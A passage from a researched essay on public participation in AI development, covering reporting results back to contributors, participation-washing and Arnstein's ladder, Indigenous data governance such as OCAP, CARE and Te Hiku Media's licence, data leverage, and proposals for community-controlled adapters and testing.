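| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Yes, anonymised | None reported | Partly, through selection rules and examples | None reported |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Yes | None reported about the outcome | Yes, publicly, for two main areas | No |
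| CoVal, 2026 | Yes | Yes, to rank new answers | Partly, through filtering rules | Only indirectly |
| PRISM and its follow-up, 2024–26 | Yes | Yes, after two years | Not applicable | Only their own earlier statements |
| DEF CON red-teaming, 2023 | Yes, without model names | None reported | No specific fixes listed | None reported |

These projects were fairly open with the public. OpenAI, for instance, published its reasons for rejecting popular proposals on political content and erotica. But a contributor who doesn't follow the company's blog may never see them. MacDuffie and colleagues make the same complaint about open science, which they think mostly benefits other scientists. A blog post or a public dataset is a passive way to share results by the UK audit's standard, because contributors have to look for it.

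OpenAI could have reached many of its contributors directly. Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of the roughly 1,000 people from the first study to help test CoVal. Each returning participant saw only prompts they had rated before, so someone must have been able to match people to their earlier answers. OpenAI could have used the same matching to show people what happened to the criteria they wrote.

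As Hitzig and colleagues describe it, researchers in the second study asked participants for more rankings but didn't ask whether the four core criteria for a prompt fairly summarized what they had said. OpenAI acknowledges that the only way to know whether a proposed rule reflects people's views is to go back and ask them. Since 685 people were already ranking answers, adding a few questions would have taken little extra effort.

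Smaller projects have let contributors review the results. Wang and colleagues asked six of their nine restorative justice practitioners to check the findings, and the practitioners whom Russo and colleagues interviewed had editorial control over the summaries. Long conversations would be impractical with 1,000 people, but a developer could still send a few dozen of them its proposed wording, with an example of how the model would now answer, and ask whether that was what they meant. The developer would still have to decide what to do when contributors disagreed, but it would find its misreadings before they affected the model.

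If an organisation recruited the contributors, the developer also has to make sure the report reaches them and not only the organisation's leaders. Participants in one Malawian study complained that researchers had consulted only the village chiefs.

### Cost, anonymity and security

Cost is a common reason for not reporting back. In *Site staff perspectives on communicating trial results to participants*, South, Bailey and colleagues (2023) estimated that the printed summary in Show RESPECT cost hospitals about £14 extra per patient. Most of the cost was staff time. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a saving of £3 to an extra £31, and it excludes printing, which the trial's organisers paid for.

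That cost is modest for a clinical trial but less so for data work. It would come to roughly $3,500 for the 200 claimants who together earned $6,000. Email is much cheaper. *Feasibility of reporting results of large randomised controlled trials to participants* reports that the organisers of a large stroke trial emailed results to 1,845 addresses. About 17% of the messages bounced, and only 17 people replied, so answering questions took little time. A developer's main expense would be writing an accurate summary, which costs about the same for 200 readers as for 20,000. The developer also has to plan for this at the start, while it can still ask people whether and how they want to hear back.

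Anonymity is a better objection to returning someone's own data, because a developer that has deliberately removed names from a dataset can't tell whose rankings are whose. It can still share the overall findings, and a recruitment company can forward them without revealing anyone's identity. But a letter about a study of benefit claimants or queer people could expose someone to the rest of their household. Findings about a very small community can also identify its members, a concern that health researchers have raised in Burkina Faso. Contributors should be able to choose a safe way to receive results, or choose not to receive them.

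Security matters mostly in red-teaming, where a detailed account of a successful attack could help others repeat it. This is a good reason to withhold the method until the developer has fixed the fault, and sometimes for longer. The developer can still tell testers privately that it has confirmed their report, or that it has decided not to act on it. There is hardly anything to hide about answer B, because anyone can ask about part-time work. The developer could tell the claimant who reported it when the fix went live, and the claimant could then ask the chatbot again.

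## Participation-washing: telling influence from its appearance

Participation-washing means presenting labour or consultation as shared power, or using it to make a decision already taken look legitimate. A developer could write to every claimant who ranked answers for the benefits chatbot, thank them for "co-designing" it, and enclose an accurate summary of the results. If the developer's managers had settled the design before the ranking began, the claimants would have had no influence over it, even though they were told the results.

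In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022, first circulated in 2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn AI developers against a habit they see in other fields. In international development, for instance, powerful agencies manufacture the consent of the communities they claim to involve. In urban design, meetings with residents often legitimize unjust plans.

They distinguish three kinds of participation. Participation as work covers anyone whose effort goes into a model, including the photographers whose pictures are in the large image dataset ImageNet and the online workers who labelled those pictures. Many of the photographers presumably never knew their pictures were used, so Birhane and colleagues wouldn't call them participants. In participation as consultation, designers ask for people's views during a short project and then decide for themselves. Participation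 as justice is a long-term partnership that tries to correct the structural causes of harm, for example by giving people a means of recourse.

Any of these can be honest. A company that advertises a labelling job as a labelling job misleads nobody, but calling it a partnership is misleading. Other definitions of participation-washing are looser. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a facade of inclusion that hides cheap or free annotation work, which fits the charge well. But Birhane and colleagues also include efforts that are "weakly-executed", and a badly run survey deserves a different criticism if nobody claimed it was more than a survey.

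### Arnstein's ladder

City planners faced the same problem half a century earlier. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, sorted US urban programmes into eight rungs by how much power residents had over the outcome. The table lists the most relevant rungs, with invented equivalents for the benefits chatbot.

| Rung | What people can do | Benefits chatbot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
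| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to someone else's plan | Claimants join a panel that exists for the launch publicity |
| 3. Informing | Hear what officials have decided | Claimants get a leaflet |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions, with no assurance that they will count | Claimants rank answers |
| 5. Placation | Give advice, which officials may reject | Two claimants join a board of twelve |
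| 6. Partnership | Negotiate | A claimants' organisation and the developer must agree on changes |
| 7–8. Delegated power and citizen control | Hold most of the seats, or run the programme | The organisation runs the chatbot |

The second rung, therapy, treats participants as the problem. Arnstein's examples include public housing programmes that got tenants' groups to promote clean-up campaigns, which diverted tenants from asking why a broken window took three months to replace in winter. Arnstein also found people tired of being consulted. One woman said "nothing ever happens with those damned questions", except that the surveyor earned $3 an hour and her own washing didn't get done.

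The ladder's best-known weakness is that it makes more control look better in every case. Arnstein called the ladder a deliberately provocative simplification, and acknowledged that reality might need 150 rungs and that neither residents nor officials were a single bloc. Tritter and McCallum, in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, argue that the ladder's exclusive emphasis on power hinders involving people in health services. The Alan Turing Institute's *Climbing the Ladder*, a teaching resource, likewise treats public empowerment as good, with exceptions.

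One of Arnstein's own cases also shows residents having influence without formal power. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, which few other places did. The two sides agreed to drop the education programme and set up credit institutions instead. This was only consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, yet it changed the plan. The residents still depended on planners who were willing to listen.

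*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) adapts the ladder of participation and other theories into four modes for AI projects. Designers may consult people, include them in deliberation, collaborate with them, or let them own the process. The paper says that ownership isn't the right goal for every project.

### How influence drains away

Organisers can lose or discard people's influence without intending to deceive anyone, often by fixing the questions beforehand. Arnstein describes survey after survey in which poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most of them didn't know what else they could have, and might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible. AI projects can narrow people's choices in a similar way. *CALMA* (2025) describes STELA, which derived rules for models from communities' judgments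 of sample dialogues, but researchers had selected the dialogues and defined the themes. Some preparation is unavoidable because people need dialogues to judge, but it does the most harm when it leaves out what they care about most.

Timing matters as much as the choice of questions. At a New Haven meeting that Arnstein recounts, residents demanded to know why they hadn't helped write a proposal for federal planning money. The director told them they would be deeply involved once the money arrived, then had them vote on whether they favoured things like a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. Researchers who spoke to Delgado and colleagues often found that stakeholders could discuss how an organisation would use AI, but not whether it would.

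Even a helpful demonstration can close off that discussion. In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 "participation brokers", the people who recruit participants and turn their contributions into something developers can use. Several brokers showed people a working model early, because few could imagine what AI might do for them until they saw it. But if a meeting of claimants opens with a demonstration of the benefits chatbot, they will probably spend the meeting discussing how to improve it.

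Brokers also have to turn stories into data fields. Suppose a claimant says that their hours change every week, that two officials gave them different advice about reporting this, and that they now turn down shifts to be safe. A spreadsheet might record this as "topic: earnings" and "sentiment: negative". The developer would learn that earnings upset people, but not that conflicting advice leads them to turn down work. Some brokers said participants became frustrated when conversations narrowed to the formats a model required. Others gave participants training, or a way to report that the data didn't reflect their interests.

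Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for projects with a reputation for collaboration, so ordinary projects may well lose more. But only two of the brokers worked in industry, and the study didn't interview participants, who might have described the same meetings differently.

Other voices are missing from the start because of how researchers recruit. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 AI projects and interviewed five researchers. Most recruitment went through organisations, and all five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. Cold calls were the main alternative, but one interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting a successful collaboration. Another interviewee warned that researchers who stay "too close to home" hear from the same people with the same interests.

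This doesn't prove that projects reach only the willing, because the study couldn't count the people who never heard about them. But these routes clearly favour people who belong to an organisation with time for researchers. Birhane and colleagues think the people who miss out are typically the worst off, such as those who have little spare time, can't read well or don't know the right people. A claimant who works irregular shifts and belongs to no organisation is hard to recruit, but is also the person most likely to be hurt by answer B's false reassurance about part-time work.

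Better recruitment can't solve a further problem with general-purpose models, which is that no single group is "the people affected". The benefits chatbot has a fairly clear public, but the model underneath it may also write poems and summarise medical notes. Suresh and colleagues attribute the "participatory ceiling" partly to corporate control, since companies answer mainly to shareholders, and a community advisory board could expose them to public criticism. But they think a ceiling would remain even if a government or an open-source community built the model, because somebody would still have to make central decisions for every setting.

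Suresh and colleagues suggest moving much of the participation to a "subfloor", a layer between the general model and each application, where nonprofits, unions or local governments would maintain shared data, tests and rules for one field. For example, claimants' organisations could jointly keep a set of questions about wages and benefits that any chatbot must answer correctly. The people who use a particular benefits office could then decide whether they wanted a chatbot at all. The subfloor is still a proposal, illustrated with hypothetical cases in healthcare, finance and journalism.

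### How often participants decide anything

Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems.

| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants shape the user interface | 80 |
| Had its leaders choose the participants | 74 |
| Involved the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Involved participants in shaping the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
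| Took input on the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Involved community members throughout | 3 |
| Let participants rule out AI | 0 |

The zero may partly reflect how the review selected papers. It included only those that described the design of an AI system, so a project whose participants rejected AI would probably not have qualified. This doesn't explain the other figures. The projects presented themselves as participatory, yet only one in ten gave people any say over the purpose. One researcher told the team, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours".

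Evidence from inside AI companies is thinner. For *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts. They concluded that participation gave the public no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs. Companies most often consulted outside experts rather than members of the public.

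One practitioner at a large company made two remarks that come close to describing participation-washing from the inside. On one project, somebody told the practitioner to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, which suggests that the organisation had already decided what it wanted to hear. The practitioner also described a company that talked to some Black people, heard from them that a product was fine, and treated the conversation as proof that the company was being fair.

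Twelve interviews can't establish how common this is. Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations, and many who accepted were already interested in the subject. The interviews also ended in January 2023, before Anthropic trained a model on public principles or OpenAI changed its Model Spec after consulting 1,000 people. Public input has now changed something at labs in at least a few cases, but the study can't show how typical they are.

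The interviews also suggest that the charge of participation-washing discourages participatory work. A company that expects the accusation whatever it does has little reason to try. Two people named the charge as an obstacle to doing such work at all, and others held back because they felt they couldn't do deeper engagement justice.

### A test that a developer could pass

Critics who allege participation-washing don't always say what would refute the charge. Sloane and colleagues suggest that justice-oriented design within a company is almost a contradiction in terms. If they are right, any company that claims to practice it is participation-washing by definition, and the accusation no longer separates better projects from worse ones. Critics could make the charge more useful by looking for four things.

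- A decision still open: when people take part, the organiser can name something it hasn't decided and at least two outcomes it would accept.
- A rule for how input counts: the organiser states it before seeing the results. It could be a voting threshold, or a promise to answer every objection in writing.
- A record of a changed outcome: an outsider can compare the original plan with what happened. Participants may sometimes endorse the original plan, so one exercise without changes proves little, but ten in a row would be suspicious.
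- A power to stop: participants or their organisation can halt the project, or the use of their data, without the organiser's permission. The freedom to leave isn't enough if the project carries on without them.

How many of these an organiser needs depends on what it claims, and the charge of participation-washing is justified when it claims more than the evidence supports. If it says only that it asked for people's views, an open decision is enough. If it says the public shaped the model, it also needs the rule and the record. Only a claim to share control requires the power to stop.

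Outsiders can sometimes conclude only that a company's claim of participant influence is unsupported, because the company may have records it hasn't published. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed suggested that publishing participatory methods could reveal commercially valuable information.

The table applies the test to Collective Constitutional AI, in which Americans voted on rules for a model, and to the 2023 red-teaming contest at DEF CON.

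| Test | Collective Constitutional AI | DEF CON red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Decision still open | Yes, the rules for an experimental model | Probably, which faults to fix |
| Rule for how input counts | Yes, a published score and cutoff | None published for fixes |
| Record of a changed outcome | Yes, a comparison of two models, and one principle added to Claude | No specific fix listed |
| Power to stop | No | No |

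The charge of participation-washing against Anthropic fails for the experimental model. The organisers invited people to help pick a chatbot's rules, and a model trained on those rules behaved measurably differently. Suresh and colleagues object that the developers kept only rules with high agreement and dropped the controversial ones. That is a fair criticism of the selection method, and outsiders can make it because the method is public.

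The invitation also told people they would play a part in a leading lab's decision-making. That claim is harder to defend. Only one of the public's principles reached Claude, and the published accounts don't give a rule for choosing it. The public had some influence on the product, but less than the invitation implied.

DEF CON does worse on the four points, but its organisers also claimed less. They accurately presented it as open testing. It would be participation-washing for a company to cite the event as evidence that the public had shaped its model, since nothing published shows that the event had that influence.

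### Which replies succeed

A developer that only ever promised to listen isn't participation-washing if participants understood this. Denver's planners gave residents no formal power and had no need to pretend otherwise. But the honest description has to reach participants, so an invitation to "co-design" a chatbot is misleading even if the exercise is described as "feedback" in the terms and conditions. Honesty also doesn't answer the separate complaint about extraction, since an open developer can still give little back.

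Some researchers make the weaker argument that any participation is better than none. Delgado and colleagues reject this as a general rule, since a token exercise can strengthen existing hierarchies or crowd out more meaningful participation. Two hours of discussion would probably not harm claimants in itself, but it would if the benefits office later refused their organisation a seat on its board because it had "already consulted claimants".

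The reply about representative samples is partly right. A panel of 1,000 adults can estimate what a whole population thinks, and filling it with the people most affected would bias the estimate. Collective Constitutional AI therefore can't be faulted for failing to empower disabled people, which wasn't its aim. But such a panel can't stand in for disabled people, and Anthropic's researchers didn't treat theirs as if it could. If 5% of adults claim disability benefits, only about 50 of the 1,000 will be claimants. Even if the developer reported their answers separately, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way.

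Developers' best argument is for keeping a veto. If a model helps someone to cause serious harm, the public will blame the company and not the people who voted on its rules, so the company needs to be able to refuse a popular request. OpenAI's decision not to allow more tailored political content is a reasonable example, particularly because OpenAI published its reason. This argument depends on the company accepting responsibility, so it is weaker for a company that denies liability for what others do with its model, as Suresh and colleagues say large technology firms have tended to do.

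The safety argument also supports less than developers may want, because it justifies a power to refuse but seldom a power to overrule someone else's refusal. If claimants want the chatbot to give firm advice on earnings and the developer thinks it makes too many mistakes, safety is a good reason to refuse. But if the developer wants to launch and the claimants' organisation objects that the chatbot still gives answer B, safety gives the developer no reason to go ahead. Both sides could hold a veto, so that the chatbot would launch only if neither used it. The claimants' veto would need an exception for cases where stopping is itself dangerous, such as when it would block an urgent correction.

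Some decisions shouldn't depend on either veto. Birhane and colleagues argue that private consultations can't replace democratic government, in which people have rights and decision-makers answer to the public. If a benefits office wanted to make the chatbot the only way to report wages, the developer could run an exemplary consultation with a published rule and a full record of changes, but claimants who had never heard of it would still be entitled to have people they could vote out of office settle the question.

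## Arrangements that give communities control

A developer could promise claimants a veto over the benefits chatbot and then ignore their vetoes. That would be harder if the claimants' organisation kept the rankings on its own computers and set the terms for using them. Indigenous peoples have worked on such arrangements for decades, at first mainly for health research and government records. How much control a community gets depends on who holds the data, who may use it, and what anyone can do about a breach.

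### OCAP and CARE

In 1998, a committee overseeing a health survey of First Nations and Inuit in Canada came up with the principles now known as OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. In *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, the First Nations Information Governance Centre says a community owns its information collectively, the way a person owns their personal information. Control can cover every stage of research that affects the community. Access lets the community see information about itself wherever it is held, and decide who else may see it. Possession means physically holding the data, which is how a community can protect its ownership.

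The Centre says OCAP exists largely because no Western law recognises a community's rights in its information, and it cites the Havasupai blood samples case as one motive. First Nations have since passed privacy laws, set up research review committees and signed data-sharing agreements. The Centre also trademarked the name OCAP after discovering that researchers were misrepresenting the principles, but the trademark doesn't protect against misuse of the data.

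Possession matters because First Nations often can't control data that the government holds. According to *Barriers and Levers for the Implementation of OCAP™* (2014), an article by the Centre, one federal department held 210 data banks of First Nations data. Canada's Access to Information Act lets people request government records. Because the Act didn't count most First Nations as governments, they couldn't stop a release once officials had removed the names. Health Canada released health-benefits data to a marketing and consulting company, which could sell it for drug marketing. No data-sharing agreement can override the Act, so the Centre tries to give the government only summaries that it would be willing to see made public.

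The government is now reviewing its access-to-information and privacy laws. *A Skewed “Modernization”* (2026) argues that the privacy reforms could further weaken public access to information, which is how outsiders find out what officials have done. An exemption for First Nations data would have to protect communities without helping officials hide their conduct.

Holding data also takes money and staff. The 2014 article describes leaders dealing with unsafe drinking water and poor housing, and communities that can't afford secure systems for their own records. When funding arrives late, communities may have to accept a contract that conflicts with OCAP or go without the funding. According to the article, having a First Nations person run a study isn't enough to make it comply with OCAP. This should stop a developer from picking one friendly individual to approve a project, but a member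 who disagrees with the community's leaders may benefit little from collective ownership.

OCAP is specific to First Nations, while the CARE principles are meant for Indigenous peoples everywhere. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) traces them to a 2018 workshop in Botswana on the tension between Indigenous rights and open data. Open-data standards aim to make datasets easy to find and reuse. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* explains that Indigenous peoples must be able to benefit from the data and that others must respect their authority over it. Non-Indigenous governments and institutions hold most Indigenous data, so CARE depends heavily on their cooperation. A university that adopted CARE and then ignored it might face embarrassment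 or trouble with a funder, but the principles don't create a legal penalty.

Indigenous governments have begun to apply these ideas to AI. The Assembly of First Nations' *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a resolution chiefs adopted by consensus, calls for strict rules in line with OCAP and for compensation when others use First Nations data. It also calls on the Canadian government to get consent from any affected First Nation before using AI in government services, particularly where people apply for benefits. That would let a First Nation refuse a benefits chatbot. But the resolution doesn't bind the government, and the Assembly had no seat on the federal task force on AI strategy.

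The Cherokee Nation in the United States has leverage over companies that want its business. A Cherokee taskforce recommended that any company hoping to work with the Nation answer a questionnaire about AI, according to UBC's *AI Reflections* (2025). The Nation has since worked with several companies on projects that include a service portal and a legal agent. It can deny a contract to a company that gives bad answers, which is much quicker than penalizing the company through a lawsuit.

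### Te Hiku's Māori speech data

Te Hiku Media, which ran the ten-day collection of Māori speech, belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, according to a media release from the public broadcaster RNZ (2024). By 2017 Te Hiku had also digitised thousands of hours of older recordings, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes how Te Hiku then used public funding to build an automatic transcription tool with a local technology company.

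Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga licence is named after the Māori word for guardianship, and its terms vary by tool. Te Hiku Media gives access to Papa Reo, its speech recognition service for other software, only to users whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. People who upload recordings to Kaituhi, the transcription tool, remain the guardians of those recordings, but Te Hiku Media forbids anyone to use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. With Rongo, a pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the speech that users share and may use it to improve its own models, for purposes that fit the licence's values and the revival of the language.

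A Rongo user is therefore in a similar position to someone who gives data to a company, except that Te Hiku answers to five iwi instead of shareholders. Māori speakers from other parts of the country have no obvious say in its decisions. Some Māori want different terms. In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, Taiuru (2021) proposes five alternatives based on Te Hiku's original licence and complains that discussions of Māori data have typically ignored traditional Māori models of property.

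Te Hiku can presumably cut off a Papa Reo user who breaks the terms. Once data has left its control, Te Hiku has to rely on the licence, and a foreign court might find it hard to decide whether a use fits Māori customs and values. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* explains that checking intentions also takes time and that the team is too small to answer every request. A New Zealand government lab has made the licence its default for Māori cultural content, and Digital.govt.nz says the lab will embed the terms in the files so they aren't lost by accident. The embedded terms help honest users, but they don't stop someone scraping the web from copying the file along with its notice.

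OpenAI got Māori speech from the web without Te Hiku's help. The Japan Times (2023) reports that its speech recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of web audio. Of these, 1,381 hours were in Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku collected in its ten days. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Te Hiku researchers Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) called it ground-breaking that a single model could transcribe several languages, but objected to how OpenAI had obtained the data.

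No licence can remove recordings from a trained model. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a thread on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, a user called mmitchell proposed retraining Whisper without Māori and rereleasing it. Someone replied that this particular version was English-only and that other versions were multilingual. Even if OpenAI had retrained all of them, anyone who had already downloaded the originals could have kept using them.

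Refusing to share its data may have given Te Hiku an advantage. Cleary (2024) reports in *Future-proofing te reo with data science* that Te Hiku's speech recognition was 92% accurate by late 2024 and, according to TIME, better than similar attempts by large technology companies. This suggests that scraped audio wasn't a full substitute for recordings collected by people who know the language, though large companies may have improved since. Measured accuracy also depends on the test, and Te Hiku has built its own Māori benchmark because of problems with a popular one.

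Te Hiku's ban on building other Māori models could still leave speakers worse off. Many of them will use whatever assistant comes with their phone, and it may keep mangling their language if its maker can't get good data. Te Hiku's answer is to supply the tools itself, which most communities couldn't afford. Mahelona (2022) says in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* that a treaty claim connected with 4G radio spectrum funded the speech recognition research, and lists $15 million in funding among Te Hiku's achievements. A language community without such money might be left with nothing if it refuses a company's bad tool.

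### Licences for African languages

Masakhane, the African translation network, has relied more on releasing its work openly, so a large company can use it as freely as a student in Lagos or Nairobi can. Newer African licences are meant to treat the two differently.

The Nwulite Obodo licence, from the Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria, has two tiers. Users in developing countries can use a dataset on open terms, while those in richer countries are expected to share benefits with the people it came from. The Esethu framework, published in 2025 with a set of isiXhosa speech recordings, includes a licence designed to put income from commercial use back into the language community. The framework's creators tested the recordings by training speech recognition models on them, but testing the licence would mean finding out whether a foreign company pays for the recordings and how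 much of the money reaches isiXhosa speakers.

When a licence charges some users more than others, those users have an incentive to find a way to pay the lower price. A foreign company could work through a local subsidiary, or build on a model that someone else trained with free access. To enforce the licence, the community would have to discover the workaround and pay a lawyer.

### Queer in AI

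An organisation can also give a community some control without owning a valuable dataset. Queer in AI, some of whose members criticised Twitter's bias bounty, runs programmes by and for queer researchers and tries to change institutions such as conferences. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, all organisers of the group, explain in *Queer In AI* (2023) that it had a president and officers for its first two years. It gave up this structure because no person or committee could represent all queer people, and because prominent activists often face harassment.

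Volunteers now do most of their organising in the same Slack workspace where members chat. Only 4 of its 49 active channels are private, and those contain personal information, so members can follow most decisions as they develop and join in. However, the people with the most free time probably have the most influence. The group's independence also depends on unpaid work, and organisers often report too little time, outside support or recognition for their volunteering.

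By 2023 the group had about 870 members in more than 47 countries, most of them in academia or industry. In its 2021–22 survey of 252 people, 127 described themselves as Caucasian and 13 as Black, African or African American. Organisers from Turkey, Colombia and India said that queer activism in their countries is mostly about survival and basic rights, and that visibility in science seems beyond a luxury. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the group has fallen short of its own participatory principles.

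This structure would make licensing data awkward. If a developer wanted to use members' judgments of a chatbot, a president could negotiate and sign a contract, but might not speak for everyone. More members could weigh in through a Slack workspace, but it isn't clear who would sign. Ovalle and colleagues raise the prior question of whether marginalized groups should help companies that put profit before those groups' safety.

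### When refusal gives a group bargaining power

Data leverage is the power a group gets from being able to withhold data that a developer wants, or to give it to someone else. The amount of power depends on what the developer could use instead. For example, if eliminating answer B is worth $100,000 to the developer and claimants' rankings would achieve this, the developer should pay at most $100,000 minus what it could gain without the rankings.

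| Developer's best alternative | Gain without the claimants | Most it would pay them |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 |
| Scraped forum posts, which remove 60% of the problem and cost $10,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Simulated claimants, which remove 90% and cost $5,000 | $85,000 | $15,000 |

Old posts and simulations go out of date when the benefit rules change, so a claimants' organisation might do better to license a yearly update than to sell all its data at once. It would also need to persuade members not to sell their own answers separately.

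In RNZ's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, Running Wolf, who works on AI for Native American languages, says many communities already refuse to work with a handful of large corporations. Companies are not legally obliged to pay communities for their data, so he suggests an Indigenous data cooperative that would compensate them. The cooperative could also stop a company from offering the work to whichever community asked for the least.

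Refusing to share data gives a group leverage only if a company wants that data. Speakers of a small language should be in a strong position when there is little audio online to scrape, but the groups whose data is hardest to replace may often be those whose business is worth least to a developer. Mahelona says Te Hiku had to build its own models because large technology companies didn't yet care about Māori, and suggests that they saw little money in it.

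### Three proposals

Some recent proposals would give communities control over part of a model or over how researchers test it. Parts of each proposal have already been tried.

| Proposal | What people have tried | What remains an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised alignment | Small add-ons that change a model's behaviour | Communities owning add-ons and withdrawing them from companies |
| Online communities as testing partners | Forums' research rules, and Wikipedia editors' work on models | Long-term partnerships across many communities |
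| Community-written stories | Training on mostly machine-written stories about AI | Training on stories that communities write |

*Decentralising LLM Alignment* illustrates its argument with two fictional products. One is a chatbot that advises voters. Separate models for each party could create echo chambers, so parties and citizens would have to agree on a common model. The other is a video game whose characters come from many communities. Each community would train its own portrayal, license it to game studios, and withdraw it if a storyline was demeaning.

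The portrayal would be a low-rank adapter, a small file of numbers that software adds to the model's existing weights. If W is a table of weights with 4,096 rows and columns, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B is a table with 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A community can therefore store and share its part without owning the model.

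An adapter partly solves the problem with Whisper, since removing it leaves the original model's weights unchanged. But a studio could secretly keep a copy of the adapter, or train its own model on dialogue that the adapter had helped to write. A claimants' organisation would be safer running the adapted chatbot on its own server, if it could pay for one. The proposal leaves the question of funding open and acknowledges that not every community has the time or expertise to train an adapter.

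One arrangement would let a faction that dislikes its community's portrayal create another. This works for game characters because several portrayals can exist side by side, though a studio could choose the faction with the easiest terms. It works less well for a benefits chatbot, because the chatbot can't give members of different factions different earnings limits.

Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, want researchers to test models with existing communities, such as Reddit forums and citizen science projects, whose members already share goals and have ways to settle disagreements. In one hypothetical example, members of a mental health forum disagree about which topics are harmful. After discussion, they decide to put warnings on posts about past struggles but remove posts that encourage harmful behaviour now.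 Researchers then add a model that identifies whether a post is about the past or the present. A survey that asked only whether to remove a post could have missed that compromise.

The detailed examples of these arrangements are hypothetical, but parts of them already exist. Wikipedia editors have curated data, built models and checked the output of tools that rate the quality of edits. Two Reddit forums, r/AskHistorians and r/changemyview, have published rules for researchers that cover scraping and privacy. Researchers who read these rules first would save members from explaining the same things to every new team. An unauthorised experiment with AI-generated comments on r/changemyview shows why such rules are needed. Some forums have banned surveys because of research burnout, which is more direct evidence of fatigue than most of what is available about AI studies.

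Zent and colleagues insist that a community must be able to refuse. They acknowledge that discussion can amplify organisers and the most active members, while people who mostly read go unheard. They also agree that participation is work, and say that researchers should still pay people when appropriate, even if the community gets a better wiki or dataset.

Wikipedia and Stack Exchange made up about 6.5% of the training text for one of Meta's Llama models, so developers already have much of what these communities wrote. Forum members can still bargain by withholding their help in judging whether a new model works. For example, if a claimants' forum discussed a chatbot's answers in a members-only area, a developer would need the forum's cooperation to learn why members rejected a particular answer.

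The third proposal is to ask communities for stories about how an AI should behave, and to train a model on them before raters rank its answers. A benefits claimant might write about a chatbot that asks whether someone's working hours vary, explains what it doesn't know, and helps them prepare a question for the benefits office. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that training on stories about well-behaved AI can improve a model's conduct, though results with the most advanced models are mixed. These researchers have mostly used machine-written stories, so their experiments don't show whether stories written by a community would work better.

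A fair test would train one copy of a model on claimants' stories and another on the same amount of machine-written text about benefits, then ask claimants to compare the answers without knowing which model produced them. Even a good result wouldn't give the writers control. Someone else would filter the stories, decide how many to use and own the finished model, and a writer who later objected couldn't withdraw a story from it. The community could keep the option to withdraw stories by training an adapter on them instead, but a small adapter might not change the model's behaviour as deeply.
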